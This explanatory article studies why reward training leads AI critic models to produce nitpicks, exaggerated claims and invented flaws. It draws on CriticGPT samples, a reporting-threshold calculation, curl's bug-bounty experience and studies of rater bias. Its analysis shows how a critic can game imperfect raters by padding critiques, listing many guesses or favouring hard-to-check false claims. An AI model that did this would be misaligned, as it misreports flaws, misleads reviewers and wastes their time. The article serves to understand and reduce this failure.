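# Why training pushes critic models toward nitpicks and invented problems

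## What is a critic model, and what counts as a nitpick or an invented problem?

A critic model is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique pointing out what is wrong with the answer. The answer may be a summary, a proof or a computer program, written by a person or another language model. A critique contains one or more claims, each reporting a single flaw, and some critiques add an overall verdict on whether the answer is acceptable. Developers use critics to help people grade a language model's answers and, increasingly, to review code before it goes into a product.

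Critic models miss flaws, as human reviewers do. They also report flaws that are too small to matter or that do not exist, and their training may be part of the reason. In training, a critic receives a reward, which is a number, for each critique it writes. If the reward is higher for critiques that merely look thorough, or for every reported flaw whether or not it is real, training will push the critic to pad its critiques and invent flaws.

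### What a critic receives and writes

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) set out the critique task in the form that OpenAI's later critic kept. Critique is one of several related tasks in the paper. A model can answer a question, decide whether an answer contains any flaw, write a critique of it, judge whether a critique is valid and helpful, or rewrite the answer in light of the critique. In one example, the task is to summarize the setting of a story about a king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique's only point is that the answer should mention the video game, and the rewritten answer does so.

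Saunders and colleagues required their critic to write a critique even when the answer was perfect and the critic had no real flaw to report. They used a separate score to decide whether to ask for a critique at all.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) moved from summaries to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. CriticGPT reads a programming question and an answer, copies out the lines it objects to and attaches a comment to each. It worked on short snippets and had only the text to go on. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer OpenAI code reviewer that can look through the whole codebase and run programs before it comments. With this access, a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false ones.

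### Why developers want one

The usual way of training an assistant such as ChatGPT depends on people comparing its answers. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as the answers improve, the remaining mistakes become more subtle and harder for those people to spot. Careful checking is also slow. The contractors who wrote critiques of code for the paper took a median of about fifty minutes per example.

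The growing volume of AI output makes reviewing harder. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each proposed code change rose by 91% in teams that had adopted AI heavily. Two of the three work for the maker of a coding-agent tool that relies on automatic review, so they have a stake in the problem. AI answers may eventually exceed what any available reviewer can check, so some researchers study whether a weaker model can usefully criticise a stronger one. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tries this, but warns that a weak critic's comments "can be helpful or misleading" and filters them before any reach the training data.

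The case for critic models rests on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. In one toy task from Saunders and colleagues, the model receives a long logical formula made of many clauses and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. Finding such a setting can be hard, but a critique of a wrong answer only has to name one false clause, and the reader can check that clause and ignore the rest. Similarly, with real summaries, people who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

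However, the asymmetry favours the reader mainly when the claim is true and specific. One failing input is enough to confirm a bug, but to dismiss an invented bug, the reader has to become convinced that no input fails, which can take as long as a full review. McAleese and colleagues raised the related concern that contractors may struggle to validate a critique that makes obscure claims.

### How preference training works

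Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce outputs, giving each one a score called a reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model learns only from this score, so training improves whatever the score measures, even if that isn't what the designers intended.

No simple program can compute the score for a task such as writing critiques, so preference training gets it from raters. Developers sample several critiques of the same answer, and raters say which are better. The developers then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments, and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. When the raters are people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other language models can also do the rating.

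CriticGPT was trained through this pipeline, with one addition. For most of the training data, contractors first inserted bugs into the code, so they had a known flaw to look for when they rated the critiques. In the last step, no rater reads the critiques that earn the reward. The critic is trained on the reward model's prediction of what a rater would have liked, so if raters tend to accept a certain kind of bad claim, the reward model will learn to reward it.

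### Four kinds of claim, and two samples from CriticGPT

Ideally, a critic's claims are true and important. A nitpick is a claim that is true but too minor to be worth the reader's attention. An exaggerated claim makes a true point but overstates its importance. An invented problem is a claim about a flaw that does not exist; papers also call it a hallucinated bug, a fake problem or a hallucinated issue. CriticGPT's raters answered separate questions about whether a critique contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one fake problem, but their form had no question about exaggeration.

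All four kinds appear in the samples that McAleese and colleagues published. The programming questions come from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), an experiment in which people solved security-related tasks with or without an AI assistant. One task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its absolute form and checks whether the resulting text starts with "/safedir".

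CriticGPT correctly objected to that check. A file in a neighbouring directory called "/safedir_old" would pass because its path also begins with "/safedir". A symbolic link (a file that points to another file) would also pass if it were inside "/safedir" but led outside it. Perry and colleagues counted a solution as fully secure only if it stopped both such links and paths that climb out of the directory with "..", so the answer failed their standard too. CriticGPT suggested using a function called `commonpath` instead, which fixes the problem with neighbouring directories but does not resolve links by itself.

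The same critique also faults the answer for opening the file in read-only mode, which "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". The function can indeed only read, but this hardly matters because the question never asked for write access, so the comment is a nitpick. It also exaggerates by mentioning "vulnerabilities", since read-only access is safer. CriticGPT also wrote of "undefined behavior or security risks" in the lines that catch any unexpected error, print a message and return nothing. Error messages can leak information, and catching every error is poor practice, but Python's behavior here is well defined. McAleese and colleagues concede in their caption that the model overstated the severity of these other issues. OpenAI's public announcement of CriticGPT used this example with only the comment about the path check.

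The invented problem is in a sample about encryption, where a participant in the experiment was asked to write one function that encrypts a string with a given key and another that decrypts it. CriticGPT found a real flaw in the answer. The code computes an authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering, and then discards it. Perry and colleagues describe a solution with this same defect, and they classed solutions that leave the message unauthenticated as only partially secure.

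CriticGPT also criticized the first line, which imports the encryption library PyCryptodome under the name `Crypto` instead of the library's "preferred namespace", `Cryptodome`. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in this sample is a hallucinated bug, but they don't identify it. The import comment is the most likely candidate. According to PyCryptodome's *Installation* page, the package named pycryptodome installs under `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a sister package, pycryptodomex, so the preference CriticGPT cited does not exist. The documentation does warn that the library clashes with its outdated predecessor, PyCrypto, if someone installs both, and it recommends the `Crypto` version only for applications that run in their own isolated environment. A short comment about this would have been fair. CriticGPT instead attached a false fact to a real, conditional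 risk, which is harder to dismiss than plain nonsense.

A third sample shows a nitpick with no exaggeration. Reviewing another participant's encryption code, CriticGPT noted that the code doesn't handle a message that is not a string, although the question specified a string.

Whether a flaw is a nitpick depends on the reader. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment, which may not be worth mentioning in someone's personal research notebook. Invented problems seem easier to identify, because there is a fact to check, but some cases are still unclear. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 AI-written code changes at three effort settings each. In 27 of the 315 reviews of correct changes, the reviewer rejected the change, and most of those rejections pointed at behaviour that the official fix shares. The reviewer had usually noticed something real in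 the code and mistaken it for a defect. That proportion is provisional, because language models sorted the rejections into these categories and no person validated the result. Reviewers also still make up problems outright. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of how commercial AI reviewers handle the instruction files that people write for coding agents, found that when the reviewers missed a flaw, they sometimes made up a different concern.

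### Precision, recall and the trouble with "false positive"

Precision is the share of a critic's claims that are real flaws. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic reports. Suppose an answer contains five real flaws, and a critic makes ten claims about it, four of them real. Its precision is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and its recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%. A more cautious critic might make only two claims about the same answer, both real, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. Which critic is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a false claim.

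Real critics show the same tradeoff. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI code reviews with human reviewers' feedback. The share of hallucinated comments ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for a Llama model, and the systems that detected more flaws tended to hallucinate more. These models are now old, and the rates will have changed.

Precision and recall are both hard to measure. Measuring recall requires knowing the total number of flaws, which nobody knows for a real answer, so researchers often check whether a critique mentions a reference bug, a flaw known in advance and often planted on purpose. Measuring precision requires someone to check every claim and decide whether a true nitpick counts as a real flaw. CriticGPT's raters answered an easier question, whether the critique contained *at least one* bad claim, but the answer depends heavily on length. If every claim independently has a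 10% chance of being false, a critique with two claims contains a false one 19% of the time, a critique with five claims 41% of the time, and a critique with ten claims 65% of the time, even though precision averages 90% at every length.

"False positive" refers to opposite errors in work on critics and work on verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer is correct. For a critic, it is a reported flaw that does not exist. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses the term for flags on clean copies of scientific papers when a panel judges those flags clearly false. For a verifier, it is an incorrect answer accepted as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines it as a reward for an incorrect response, and *SLMJury* (2026) as judging an incorrect solution to be correct. Many false positives therefore mean that a critic is too harsh but a verifier is too lenient. Calling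 a reported flaw that is not real a "false alarm" avoids the confusion.

False-alarm rates can also mislead, because the denominator varies. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* divides false flags by all the flags a system raised. With a more structured prompt for reviewing machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5's false flags fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

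Invented problems do harm in several ways. They can cause sound work to be marked down. OpenAI admits that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems that CriticGPT had hallucinated. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), on automatic feedback for statistics exams, describes students losing credit for writing 0.30€ where the answer key had 30 cents, and perhaps losing more time wondering what else the grader could have meant. Invented problems also prompt needless changes, and a model that revises its answer after a critique can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found few such reversals in its own method, while *ReCrit* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy dropped after it received a critic's feedback. Checking invented problems also takes time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring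 data, stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026 after a flood of worthless ones, many of them AI-generated. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, complained in a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* that such reports sometimes take "a long time to debunk". In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the payments for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'".

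## When does it pay a critic to report a doubtful flaw?

The curl maintainers blamed their payments because a reporter could gain a lot from a real bug and lose almost nothing by making one up. A critic model's reward can create the same incentive. Whether it does depends on how much the critic is rewarded for reporting a flaw, how much it is penalized for a false one, and how often false claims are caught.

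### The reporting threshold

Suppose a critic notices a possible flaw that is real with probability p. If the critic leaves the flaw out of the critique, the reward is zero. If the critic reports it, the reward is b when a rater accepts the claim and −c when the rater rejects it. The rater accepts every true claim but rejects a false one only with probability q.

The average reward for reporting is therefore

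pb + (1 − p)(1 − q)b − (1 − p)qc

which simplifies to

b − (1 − p)q(b + c)

In other words, the critic collects b for every claim, but has to hand it back and pay c as well whenever the rater catches a false one, which happens with probability (1 − p)q. Reporting pays when the average is above zero, which means when

p > 1 − b / (q(b + c))

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold. If b and c are both 1 and the rater catches every false claim, the threshold is 50%. A critic gains 0.2 per claim on average by reporting flaws that have a 60% chance of being real, and loses 0.2 if the chance is 40%. If the rater catches only half of the false claims, the threshold drops to zero. A claim that is certainly false then averages zero, since it gains 1 half the time and loses 1 the other half, so any claim that might be true has a positive expected reward. Raising the penalty c to 3 brings the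 threshold back to 50%.

The table gives the threshold for other values, with a reward of 1 for an accepted claim.

| Penalty for a caught false claim | Rater catches all false claims | Rater catches half | Rater catches a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | every guess pays | every guess pays | every guess pays |
| 1 | 50% | every guess pays | every guess pays |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | every guess pays |
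| 9 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Even a perfect rater can't discourage guessing unless the critic is penalized when it is caught. A large penalty can make up for a careless rater, but it also discourages the critic from reporting real flaws that it is unsure about.

Test-takers face the same problem when deciding whether to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that language models guess partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Some exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers, and the paper proposes doing the same for models. With a penalty of 1, it is worth answering above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 9, above 90%, as in the table's column for a perfect rater. (The paper also pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but it should be 3.) Exam graders catch nearly every mistake because they have an answer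 key. The paper notes that a language model used as a grader, as in the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, may sometimes mark a wrong answer as correct. A critic's rater is usually in a similar position, since nobody has a complete list of the real flaws.

The critic doesn't have to do this calculation, because reinforcement learning will gradually lead it to make more doubtful claims if they get more reward than silence on average. How closely its behaviour would match the threshold is less certain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 27B model when it could either answer a question or abstain. With no instructions about how sure to be, it answered when its confidence was above about 39%. When the researchers gave it an explicit threshold, it followed the instruction only partly. A one-point rise in its confidence offset a rise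 of about two-thirds of a point in the threshold. The experiment used instructions, not rewards, so it shows that a model's confidence can guide what it reports, but not how precisely training would set the cutoff.

### Obscure claims and nitpicks

So far q has been the same for every claim, but some false claims are much easier to catch than others. If a critic says that a function crashes on an empty list, the rater can run it on an empty list. If it says that two processes might interfere under heavy load, the rater may have no practical way to check.

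When raters miss some false claims, a claim that is less likely to be true can get a higher reward. With b and c again equal to 1, a claim with a 60% chance of being true that the rater can always check gets an average reward of 0.2. A claim with only a 20% chance of being true, but which the rater would catch only 30% of the time if it were false, gets 0.52. A critic trained on this reward would drift towards claims that are hard to check, even though nobody meant to encourage them. McAleese and colleagues' worry about obscure claims is therefore partly about what the critic learns, as well as about the raters' workload.

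Nitpicks are true, so p is 1 and a penalty for false claims doesn't apply to them. Lowering their reward doesn't remove the incentive to report them either, because a critic that earns a tenth as much for a nitpick as for a serious flaw still gains by adding one. The critic has a reason to leave out a nitpick only if adding it lowers the total reward.

Training can reward exaggeration in a similar way. If a claim gets a higher reward when it sounds serious, and raters rarely dispute how serious a real flaw is, the critic gets the most reward by describing every flaw as severe.

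### Why finding one known bug rewards long lists

Developers can also base the reward on a reference bug. If the critic gets 1 when any of its claims matches the bug and 0 otherwise, adding false claims does not lower its reward.

If each guess has a 10% chance of naming the bug, independently of the others, a critic that makes one guess earns the reward 10% of the time. With ten guesses it earns the reward 65% of the time, because the chance that all ten miss is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty guesses it earns the reward 88% of the time, even though nine out of ten claims still miss the bug on average.

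Each new guess adds less than the one before, and the tenth adds slightly less than four percentage points. But every guess adds something, so the critic should never stop. Even a small penalty per guess changes this. If the penalty is 0.05, the seventh guess is still worth making because it adds 0.053, but the eighth is not because it adds only 0.048.

A long list of possible flaws helps a critic most when the reference bug is hard to find. If a single guess would find it 90% of the time, nine more add little. OpenAI deliberately made the bugs in CriticGPT's training data hard to find. It asked the contractors who planted them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

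CriticGPT's reward depended on more than the planted bug, because the reward model learned from the contractors' overall ratings. OpenAI had told the contractors to prefer accurate, concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that long critiques covering many points tended to score higher for catching the planted bug and for covering all the serious problems. These critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

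### Critics that can't report "no flaw found"

The threshold assumes that the critic can stay silent and get zero reward. Some training setups don't allow this, and a critic that must write something will report its best available claim even if that claim is probably false.

Saunders and colleagues prompted their critic to say whether there were any critiques of an answer and, if so, to write one. In the training examples of critiques, the word "Yes" always came before the critique, so the critic only learned what to write once the existence of a flaw was settled. This mattered more as answers improved, because human reviewers found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the answers from the best models, compared with less than 15% for the weakest ones.

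One of their samples shows what happens when a critic has little to criticize. The answer summarizes why Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, wanted a narrower view of human rights. The model estimated a 0.51 probability that the answer contained any flaw. The researchers drew eight critiques from the model, and five remained after they removed duplicates. All five were about the word "principals", which should have been "principles". Three gave the right correction, but one suggested adding an "l" and another suggested adding an "a", either of which would have produced a new misspelling.

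Saunders and colleagues had reasons for this design. They used one score to decide when to ask for a critique and had a second that could discard unhelpful critiques afterwards. They also trained the critic to imitate human-written critiques, without reinforcement learning, so a reward did not cause the comments on "principals".

Reinforcement learning on top of such a format would make the problem worse. When raters compare critiques, one ranks highest even if the answer is perfect and all of the critiques are bad. Allowing an empty critique solves this only if raters score it well. If they deduct 1 point for an empty critique, and b and c are also 1, the threshold with a perfect rater falls from 50% to zero, because a wrong guess loses no more points than an empty critique.

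### Training data in which nearly everything is broken

The probability that a doubtful claim is true also depends on how common the bug is, which can differ between training and use. Suppose a pattern appears three times as often in code with a certain bug as in code without it. If 90% of the programs in training have the bug, the odds of a bug are 9 to 1 before seeing the pattern and 27 to 1 after, a probability of 96%. If only 20% of the programs in use have the bug, the same pattern gives odds of 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. With a reporting threshold of 50%, the critic should report the bug in training but not in use, and it can't infer from the code that the odds have changed.

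Strong evidence mostly removes the difference. If the pattern were 100 times as common in code with the bug, the probabilities would be 99.9% and 96%. A lopsided training set therefore mainly encourages false alarms in doubtful cases. (It also distorts rewards that check only the overall verdict, since "flawed" is then usually the right answer.)

Many critics learn mostly from flawed work. For the toy tasks in their paper, Saunders and colleagues generated 50,000 example critiques, all of wrong answers. CriticGPT's training data included some unmodified code alongside the code with planted bugs, but raters agreed less about critiques of the unmodified code, and training on it produced worse critics. Adding more sound code would make the mix more realistic, but it would also have given CriticGPT's reward model noisier ratings.

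### When guessing is useful

Reporting a low-confidence claim isn't always bad. Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model notices more flaws than it can explain. They gave it two answers to the same question and picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how severe the flaw was.

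They noted that critiques let a model find flaws by "trying out" critiques it has low confidence in, since the person discards the bad ones. They expected this benefit to be small for larger models but also called it a real advantage of having a person involved. On two toy tasks, addition and reading comprehension, a program checked the critiques perfectly, and choosing answers by their critiques worked better than choosing them by the model's own estimate of their quality. They suspected that the perfect checker explained this but didn't investigate.

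They also found that people could use longer lists without losing much time. Reviewers working alone wrote an average of 0.74 critiques per summary. They wrote 1.06 when shown four critiques from the model and 1.31 when shown eight. They took about 6.3 minutes whether they worked alone or saw eight critiques.

The extra critiques also held up reasonably well. In the main experiment, some summaries had a deliberate flaw, and the people who wrote the summaries judged whether the reviewers' critiques were valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques written with the model's help and 73% of those written without it, so they rejected more than a quarter in both cases. Those summaries were at most a paragraph long. An unreliable critic's guesses take little of a reader's time if the reader can check each one in seconds, but checking a claim about a large program can take hours, and the critic's reward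 usually doesn't account for that time.

### What happened when curl paid for bugs

Bug bounties give people a similar incentive. Curl started paying for reports of security flaws in 2019 through HackerOne, a platform that connects software projects with outside security researchers. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg reviewed the first 477 reports. Of these, 73 described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311, or 65%, described neither. Curl paid an average of 1,220 dollars for each rewarded flaw. When curl rejected a report as not applicable, HackerOne lowered the reporter's reputation score, which Stenberg called a mild deterrent.

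In the threshold, q was high because curl's maintainers were good at catching false claims, but the penalty c was close to zero. The main deterrent was the work of writing a report, and AI tools made that much easier. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) states that the share of reports describing a confirmed vulnerability fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. Even at 5%, a payment of 1,220 dollars would be worth 61 dollars per report on average. Results differed widely between reporters, since one researcher earned 25 of the first 69 payments, and someone submitting unchecked AI output would expect much less than the average.

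Most of the burden of bad reports fell on the maintainers. Each report occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour or more, sometimes up to three hours each. Obviously bad reports took a few minutes to debunk, while long, good-looking ones took the most time, so a reporter who made a false claim more convincing also took up more of the team's time. The payment also rose with severity, from about 500 dollars for a minor flaw to almost 5,000 for a serious one. In a talk covered by LWN, Stenberg complained that "every report is labeled critical".

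Penalties didn't work well because a reporter with a poor reputation score or a ban could open a new account the next day. Curl also added a form for reporters to disclose AI use, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

Bounties don't fully explain curl's rise in reports, though, because other open-source projects that paid them, including Ruby, Node and Rails, did not see a similar rise over the same year. Stenberg suspects that payment was a large part of curl's problem but doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others. He also thought that many reporters believed they were helping but had been misled by AI.

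The reports curl received after the payments stopped don't settle the question either. Their number fell at first, but curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email summary, *Daniel's week*, on 12 February 2026 that it was too early to draw conclusions. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the payments. By the *Daniel's week* of 11 April, reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate. Most were written with AI help and their quality was now high, though they commonly described ordinary bugs as security flaws. Later that spring, Stenberg wrote on his blog that the quality was "way higher than ever before". Because curl had changed platforms twice and the AI tools had probably improved, it is unclear how much of the change came from ending the payments.

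AI reports can also exaggerate when nobody is paying for them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received from a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", though he added that curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as one.

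Curl's bounty shows how people respond to a reward with little downside, but it isn't evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a critic. The payment affected who submitted reports and how carefully they checked them. It did not change the AI models that wrote the reports. In training, each reward changes the critic, so a small advantage for guessing can build up over many updates.

### What the calculation leaves out

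The 65% figure for ten guesses assumes that they are independent, but guesses from one critic often aren't. If all ten depend on the same misunderstanding of the code, they will all be wrong, and ten guesses are no better than one. The five comments on "principals" were close to this, since they all depended on one spelling mistake. Guesses can also complement each other. If a bug must be in one of ten functions, a critic that names all ten is certain to include the right one.

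The formula also treats q as fixed, although raters get tired and run out of time. Suppose a rater has time to check four claims in each critique and accepts the rest. If a critique has four claims, the rater catches every false one, and with b and c both equal to 1 the threshold is 50%. If it has eight, the rater catches half of the false ones on average and the threshold falls to zero, so a longer critique makes guessing safer. A tired rater could instead mark down every long critique, which would discourage real findings along with false ones.

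Critic training also lacks the penalty of a bad reputation. People soon stop listening to a colleague who keeps reporting imaginary bugs, but a critic's false claims usually don't count against its next critique. The contractors who compared CriticGPT's critiques with others never knew which model or person had written them. This kept the comparison fair, but it also meant that they couldn't take a critic's earlier false alarms into account. A reward model could partly replace reputation by learning that a certain kind of claim is usually false, if raters catch such claims often enough for it to learn the pattern.

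Finally, developers who use preference training set b and c indirectly, through raters' choices. McAleese and colleagues imagine two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes no errors but raises only two minor quibbles. A rater who prefers the first accepts a false claim in exchange for learning about the serious bug, and one who prefers the second rewards nitpicks. The reward model learns from thousands of such choices, so they determine how much reward a doubtful claim earns.

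## What do human and AI raters reward in a critique?

The reward model learns from raters, so a bias that barely shows in a single comparison can affect everything the critic writes. Some of the evidence about these biases comes from people and language models rating critiques. The rest comes from ratings of ordinary answers and is less certain to apply to critics.

### What CriticGPT's contractors scored

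After planting a bug in a program, a CriticGPT contractor saw four critiques side by side. Three came from models, and the fourth, called the gold critique, was the contractor's own description of the bug.

The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions: whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained at least one nitpick, whether it contained at least one fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the other critiques. On all but the last question, a 4 meant "I'm unsure". The contractor also explained the scores in writing, and a more experienced colleague checked a sample of the work.

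McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model to predict only the overall score, so a 7 on the fake-problem question had no direct effect on the critic's reward. An invented problem lowered that reward only if it lowered the contractor's general opinion of the critique.

The contractors' choices suggest that this penalty was small. On code where ChatGPT had made the mistake by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons, although the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented problems. That may have been sensible, since CriticGPT's critiques were also more comprehensive. A second comparison is harder to explain this way. Some contractors wrote critiques by deleting, editing or adding comments in CriticGPT's draft. These joint critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer bad claims, yet raters preferred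 them to purely human critiques only 60% of the time, no better than CriticGPT alone. The gap is within the margin of error, and the contractors may have deleted some useful comments too. Still, if raters had cared much about false claims, the joint critiques should have done better.

The models' critiques were also longer, averaging 310 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 126 for human critiques in the part of the training data that includes both. Raters may have liked the extra bugs, the extra length or both, and these comparisons can't show which.

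Contractors typically scored their own gold critiques higher than independent raters later did, though they occasionally admitted that a model's critique was more helpful. This bias probably worked against long lists. A gold critique described only the planted bugs, so it was short and contained no guesses. If the reward model learned from these inflated scores, it learned to favour such critiques. For the final evaluation, McAleese and colleagues made sure that no contractor rated their own critique.

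### Agreement about the planted bug and about everything else

McAleese and colleagues also checked how often two contractors agreed when rating the same critiques. They agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the reference bug, and significantly less on whether it contained a nitpick or covered all the severe problems. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when the critiques were about poorly rated code sampled at random from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed much more often on planted bugs, where they had a description of the bug.

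The description probably helped, but the planted bugs were also more severe on average than the bugs contractors had previously found in ChatGPT's answers, so a critique that missed a planted bug may have been easier to mark down.

Disagreement between raters weakens the penalty for invented problems. It doesn't favour them by itself, because a rater who chooses at random picks the accurate critique half the time. But if half of all raters choose at random and the rest prefer the accurate critique 80% of the time, the accurate critique wins only 65% of the time, and the reward model learns a smaller difference between the two. The contractors agreed more about the planted bug, so the reward model gets clearer information about whether the critic found that bug than about whether its other claims were true.

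Raters who can't judge a claim may go by something easier to see, such as how thorough the critique looks, rather than choose at random. McAleese and colleagues gave the influence of style on raters' preferences as one reason for planting bugs.

### What padding does to a review's score

Scientific peer reviews are critiques too, and *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of whether people rate them higher for being longer. The trial took place at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers picked one review of each of ten papers and made a longer version by hand without adding substance. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions as sentences and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

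The trial had 458 participants, all reviewers or senior reviewers from the same conference who had relevant expertise and had not handled these papers. Each received a paper and either the original or the padded version of its review, chosen at random. They did not know the experiment was about review length.

The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. Participants also rated four narrower criteria on a 5-point scale. The score for whether the review "covers all the required aspects" rose most, by 0.83 points. Constructiveness rose by 0.37, how well the review supported its judgments by 0.31, and its understanding of the paper by 0.25. The padding added no new support, so participants mistook at least some of the extra text for evidence. Senior reviewers seemed somewhat less affected than ordinary ones, with a gain of 0.39 against 0.58, but only 124 senior reviewers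 took part.

This is better evidence about length than the CriticGPT comparisons, because the two versions had the same content. But the result may not carry over fully to critic training. The original reviews were short, and padding one that already runs to 800 words might not help it. The participants were volunteers with expertise in the field, while CriticGPT's raters were paid contractors, who could be more or less careful. The padding also listed no extra flaws, whereas a critic can lengthen its critique with nitpicks. Nitpicks look more like real work than a copied abstract does, so the effect could be larger, but a rater who recognises them could also mark the critique down.

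Raters have some reason to treat length as a good sign. *On the peer review reports* (2023) found that papers with longer referee reports tended to receive more citations, and took this as a sign that detailed reports improve papers. Referees may also have written more about papers that interested them. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers sent out a fictitious manuscript with known flaws for review. Editors gave somewhat higher scores to reviews that found more of the flaws. But if longer critiques earn more reward, reinforcement learning will teach a critic to lengthen its critiques, and length will stop being a clue to quality.

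Experts can score the same review differently even when they agree on what makes a review good. The trial's participants and the other evaluators at the conference often disagreed with each other, as CriticGPT's contractors did. Goldberg and colleagues put the disagreement between two people rating the same reviews at 28% to 32%, about the same as for reviewers rating papers.

### How critiques change what reviewers find

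Raters also decide which of a critic's claims to believe. In the assistance experiment by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers saw a model's critiques ranked by its own estimate of how helpful each one was, with the estimates displayed. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list, and they edited only about 15% of the critiques they copied.

Reviewers working alone found something to criticize in 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Reviewers with the model's critiques found something in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The number of flaws rose at every level of severity, but most for minor ones. The largest category was omissions, which are easy to suggest because a short summary always leaves something out.

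Saunders and colleagues tested whether the critic helped reviewers find real flaws they would have missed or just led them to nitpick, using summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't, so the critiques did help people see real problems. The summary writers also accepted a similar share of critiques from both groups (71% with help, 73% without).

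The nearly constant share of valid claims is a fair reply to the charge that people accepted false claims, but nitpicks count as valid, so it doesn't show whether the extra claims were worth reading. The number of bad claims also grew. Valid claims rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that rejected claims rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39, an increase of roughly 70%. The check also covered only the deliberately flawed summaries, not the model's own, where the rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

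McAleese and colleagues found something similar when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique rated them that low only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The 24% also depends on the contractors being right about the flaws CriticGPT showed them.

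These experiments measured how reviewers use critiques but did not train a critic on the results. If developers rewarded a critic whenever reviewers adopted its claims, the critic could probably gain extra reward most easily by making valid but minor claims, since reviewers adopted more of those than any other kind.

### Do harsh critics seem more competent?

Raters might reward harshness as well as length if people think better of a reviewer who finds fault. The usual evidence is psychologist Teresa Amabile's 1983 study "Brilliant but Cruel". According to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023), she edited New York Times book reviews to make them positive or negative, then asked people to rate the reviewers' intelligence and competence. People rated the negative reviewers as smarter. They also found them significantly less likeable, according to the abstract reproduced in the blog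 post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*.

Amabile's study is a reason to test whether AI raters and human contractors prefer harsh critiques, but it doesn't show that they do. Her participants rated the reviewer, while a critic model's raters score the critique itself. The participants thought negative reviewers were more intelligent even when independent judges considered the positive review better and more forceful, so ratings of the text would have favoured the positive review. The abstract also mentions earlier research with apparently contradictory results, and a direct replication is hard to find.

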